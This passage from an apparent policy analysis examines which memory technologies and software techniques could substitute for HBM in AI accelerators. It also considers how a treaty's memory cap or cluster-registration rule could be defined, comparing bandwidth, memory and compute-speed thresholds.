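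High-bandwidth flash could hold the weights more cheaply. It stacks flash, the memory used in solid-state disks, in much the same way as HBM. Ma and Patterson expect one stack to hold 512 GB and supply 1.6 TB/s. *TileLens* (2026), a paper on organizing data for such memory, puts the capacity at 8 to 16 times that of an HBM stack. But flash is slow to respond and wears out with repeated writing. It suits finished weights, which don't change while a model runs, but not training, which changes every weight at every step. It may also run hot. *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* (2026) gives an expected power of up to 80 watts per stack, twice that of HBM.

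### What software can save

Software can reduce the need for HBM on chips people already own. Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 8 would reduce the 100 GB in the example to 50 GB and double the maximum speed for one user. The gain also depends on how well the chip handles 4-bit numbers. In InferenceX, a benchmark run by SemiAnalysis, switching a B200 from one 4-bit format to another that it supports directly cut the cost of output by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.7.

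Newer models also need smaller caches. Davies and colleagues calculate that Llama 3 405B needs about 1,400 GB, including its weights, to serve 32 users with 128,000 tokens of context each. DeepSeek-V3 needs only 762 GB, although it has far more parameters.

Operators can move caches to cheaper memory when the AI chip doesn't need them immediately. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system can keep them in up to 1.5 TB of LPDDR attached to its general-purpose processor, according to HotHardware's *AMD MI455X Could Combine HBM4 And LPDDR For Massive AI Memory Capacity*. Huawei's Unified Cache Manager, announced in August 2025, sorts cached data among HBM, ordinary DRAM and solid-state disks according to how soon the AI chip is likely to need it. This saves HBM capacity, but the data still has to return to fast memory before the chip uses it.

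The same approach is more effective in training. Training needs roughly 16 bytes per parameter, of which 12 usually hold the optimizer's records and a high-precision copy of the weights. The system uses these only once in each training step, so it can keep them in the server's ordinary memory. HBM then needs to hold only about 4 bytes per parameter, plus intermediate results. A group of chips at the MIRI draft's limit of 1,280 GB could then train a model of up to about 320 billion parameters instead of 80 billion. The threshold would be much weaker than it looks if it counted only HBM.

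Patel and colleagues observe that developers stop using tricks like this whenever new chips have more memory, then build larger models until the memory is full again. They would presumably use the tricks again under a cap, so the first cuts in HBM might affect developers less than expected.

But cutting HBM can reduce output by far more than the share of memory removed if too little is left to arrange the model efficiently. In InferenceX tests with a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, Nvidia's GB300 produced up to 2.83 times as much output as the GB200, which has a third less HBM but similar bandwidth. SemiAnalysis attributes the gain to the extra memory.

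### Which substitutes would defeat a cap

| Substitute | For training | For running models | Available in volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older HBM | Works well | Works well | Now |
| LPDDR or GDDR | Probably works, with more chips and power | Works, but slowly for each user | In one to two years |
| On-chip SRAM | Impractical for large models | Very fast but expensive | Now |
| Stacked DRAM | Unproven and short of capacity | Promising | 2027 at the earliest |
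| High-bandwidth flash | Unsuitable on its own | Useful for holding weights | Still in development |

LPDDR is the biggest threat to a cap meant to limit training. It is already mass-produced in several countries, including China, and its lower bandwidth matters least in training. The missing component is a processor with enough memory connections and a fast network. An estimate of one to two years to develop one may be optimistic for a company starting from nothing. For comparison, d-Matrix had test silicon in September 2025 and doesn't expect to launch Raptor until 2027.

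A cap would be more effective against people who want to run large models quickly for many users, including for reinforcement learning. They could still use SRAM chips or large numbers of LPDDR cards, but would pay more for each token. If stacked DRAM performs as its makers project, this cost difference could also disappear within a few years.

The cap would also help chipmakers replace HBM with LPDDR, because memory makers could use some of the wafers freed from HBM to make LPDDR. An accelerator with 480 GB of LPDDR uses as much of it as 40 phones with 12 GB each.

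### Definitions that follow the substitutes

A treaty could define the controlled product by its bandwidth, whatever kind of memory it uses. The US rule already does this for DRAM, and the same test would cover most DRAM stacked on a processor. The treaty would have to extend the test to flash. It would also have to count custom memory dies when they leave the memory factory, because a die that goes straight under a processor may never be sold separately.

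A bandwidth threshold for individual memory components doesn't work for LPDDR. In Ma and Patterson's comparison, a single LPDDR module has about a thirtieth of the bandwidth of an HBM4 stack, and an accelerator gets high bandwidth by using many modules. Any threshold low enough to cover the module would also cover the memory in phones.

Governments could instead measure the total bandwidth of the finished device. But a limit of 500 GB/s per device would cover Sony's PlayStation 5 Pro and many gaming graphics cards, so millions of households would own controlled hardware. A limit of 1 TB/s would exempt the console but still cover Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB of memory and about 1.8 TB/s of bandwidth. Exempting the RTX 5090 too would leave a gap, because four of these cards could hold the 100 GB of weights in the earlier example and generate up to about 72 tokens per second,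 nearly as many as a B200.

It makes more sense to exempt single devices and register large groups, as Rahman recommends, based on both computing speed and accelerator memory. The choice of measure still matters a great deal. The table shows how many chips of each kind would match the speed, memory or bandwidth of 16 H100s if the rule counted every type of memory.

| Chip | Speed limit (8-bit) | Memory limit (1,280 GB) | Bandwidth limit (54 TB/s) |
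|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Intel D-series | 25 | 3 | 36 |
| Groq 3 | 26 | 2,560 | 1 |

A memory limit that included LPDDR would require a small company to register a server with three Intel cards, which together are about as fast as two H100s. It would also cover an animation studio with 40 RTX 5090s. A limit that counted only HBM would exempt both but would allow unlimited LPDDR accelerators. The bandwidth limit gives a reasonable result for the Intel card but would cover a single Groq chip with half a gigabyte of memory. Only the speed limit gives sensible results in all four cases.

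Computing speed should be the main test for large clusters. A memory test would still help against secret distributed training, but it should cover systems with slower memory only if they exceed some minimum computing speed, perhaps that of four or five H100s, so that small servers stay exempt.

A production cap can't use cluster limits, so it needs another component to count alongside HBM. Processor wafers are the obvious choice, because every substitute still needs processors and most need more of them. Replacing one Rubin with thirteen Intel cards saves eight HBM stacks but requires thirteen processors. Someone avoiding an HBM cap this way would therefore leave a larger trace in the foundries' records.

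Those records would have to cover much more than TSMC's most advanced lines. Samsung makes Groq's chips, and DFSX says it uses a 14-nanometer process, a generation also used for chips in many ordinary products. Foundries would need to report wafers by customer and design, and someone would have to examine the designs to identify the AI chips. Packaging records would help with flash and some stacked memory, but not with LPDDR or GDDR cards, which any competent electronics factory can assemble.
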